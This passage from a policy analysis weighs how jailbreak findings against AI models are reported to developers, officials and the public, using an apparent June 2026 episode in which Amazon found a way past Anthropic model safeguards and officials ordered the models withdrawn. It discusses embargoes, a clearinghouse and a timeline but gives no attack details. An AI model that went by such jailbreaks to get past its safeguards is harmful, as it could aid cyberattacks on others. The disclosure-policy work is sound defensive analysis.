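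Banning such reports would be a mistake, because rivals and partners have some of the best testers and the international standards let anyone report. A norm could instead require a commercial reporter to state its interests, supply a way to reproduce the attack and confirm that the developer has the same material. The reporter's motive matters much less once a neutral tester can rerun the attack. Officials should be most cautious when a company passes on an alarming claim by phone and gives them nothing to check, because motive matters most then.

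### When should other developers and the public hear?

If a jailbreak works on several companies' models and only one company fixes it, attackers can still use it on the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, like CNAS, therefore propose that someone check which other models are affected. The 2025 CERT/CC case shows that one coordinator can notify many companies. But each notice creates another chance of a leak, and some notices may go to companies with weak security. Until there is a fix, a coordinator could notify only the companies whose models are affected.

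The public should usually be told later and in less detail. Under the CNAS plan, officials would authorise disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let the finder publish a general account once the embargo ends. Their approach is better when disclosure could embarrass the government, because officials could otherwise delay publication to hide a poor decision. But an embargo with a fixed end suits jailbreaks less well than software flaws. If a jailbreak also works on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, nobody can fix every copy, and the prompt may never be safe to publish.

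Officials who restrict a popular product also owe the public an explanation sooner than that. On the first day, they could name the kind of harm and the temporary measures, then disclose the technique later or not at all.

### The June events under the proposed rules

The table compares what happened with what would probably have happened if an independent clearinghouse, the CNAS process and the minimum warning had all existed in June 2026.

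| Time (Eastern) | What happened | Under the proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–11 | Amazon found a way past some safeguards and probably told Anthropic. | Amazon files one report. Anthropic, the government and any other affected developer receive it together. |
| Thursday, June 11 | Amazon's chief executive described the finding to the White House and the Treasury Secretary. | He can still call. The Treasury Secretary refers him to CAISI and the NSA, which have the report. |
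| Thursday evening to Friday morning | At least five other companies called officials. | Staff ask each company for its own evidence and learn which are repeating Amazon. |
| Friday morning | Officials and Anthropic disagree about whether they were already talking. | Dated messages settle this. CAISI runs the attack on Fable 5 and on weaker models. |
| About 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without details. | Officials identify the report and ask for a temporary measure that day. |
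| About 2:30 p.m. | The deadline passed while Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. | Anthropic sends cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Both sides compare test results. |
| 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrived. | Lutnick can still send it. |
| About 10 p.m. | Both models were offline. | Fable 5 probably stays online with limits, unless Lutnick has sent the letter. |

The Friday tests are realistic. By that evening, Anthropic had checked whether other models could do what was described in the report it believed officials were relying on. CAISI could have made the same comparison by early afternoon if it had received the paper on Thursday. It would probably have found that the technique worked and that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. Testing the technique on harder targets might have taken days, so officials would still have faced some uncertainty at 1 p.m.

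That evidence points to a patch and perhaps a temporary limit on cybersecurity requests on the CNAS scale of responses. Detailed talks could have started on Friday instead of Saturday, and the two sides' engineers could have met before Monday. The final classifier might still have taken more than two weeks, but most customers could have used Fable 5 in the meantime.

A rule that finders must tell the developer first would have changed little, because Amazon probably did so. FLARE-AI and the 2025 recommendations mainly improve the path from finder to developer, which seems to have worked in June. The failure came afterwards, when officials asked for a withdrawal without confirming which report had alarmed them. The clearinghouse would have prevented that confusion. The CNAS process would have given officials better evidence, but would have prevented the confusion only if they had also agreed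 to share that evidence with Anthropic.

Telling the government earlier could have made things worse. If officials had received Amazon's report on June 10 and reacted as they did two days later, Anthropic would have lost its models sooner, and nothing in the proposals would have prevented that. CNAS acknowledges that its process "would not make decisions for the government", and the clearinghouse would have no authority over the Commerce Department.

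Some of the reported reasons for the order, such as suspected Chinese access to Mythos, were also unrelated to a jailbreak. A low severity rating for Amazon's technique would not have addressed those concerns, but it would have made it harder for officials to present the jailbreak as the only reason.

If CAISI had found that the same technique let Fable 5 break into well-defended systems that every weaker model had failed to breach, officials could have justified closing public access, and Anthropic would have had much less to argue about. The model might have gone offline the same evening, but Anthropic's engineers would have known what to repair.

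The rules would not have helped OpenAI two weeks later, because officials did not publicly report any flaw in GPT-5.6 for the clearinghouse to grade or CAISI to reproduce.
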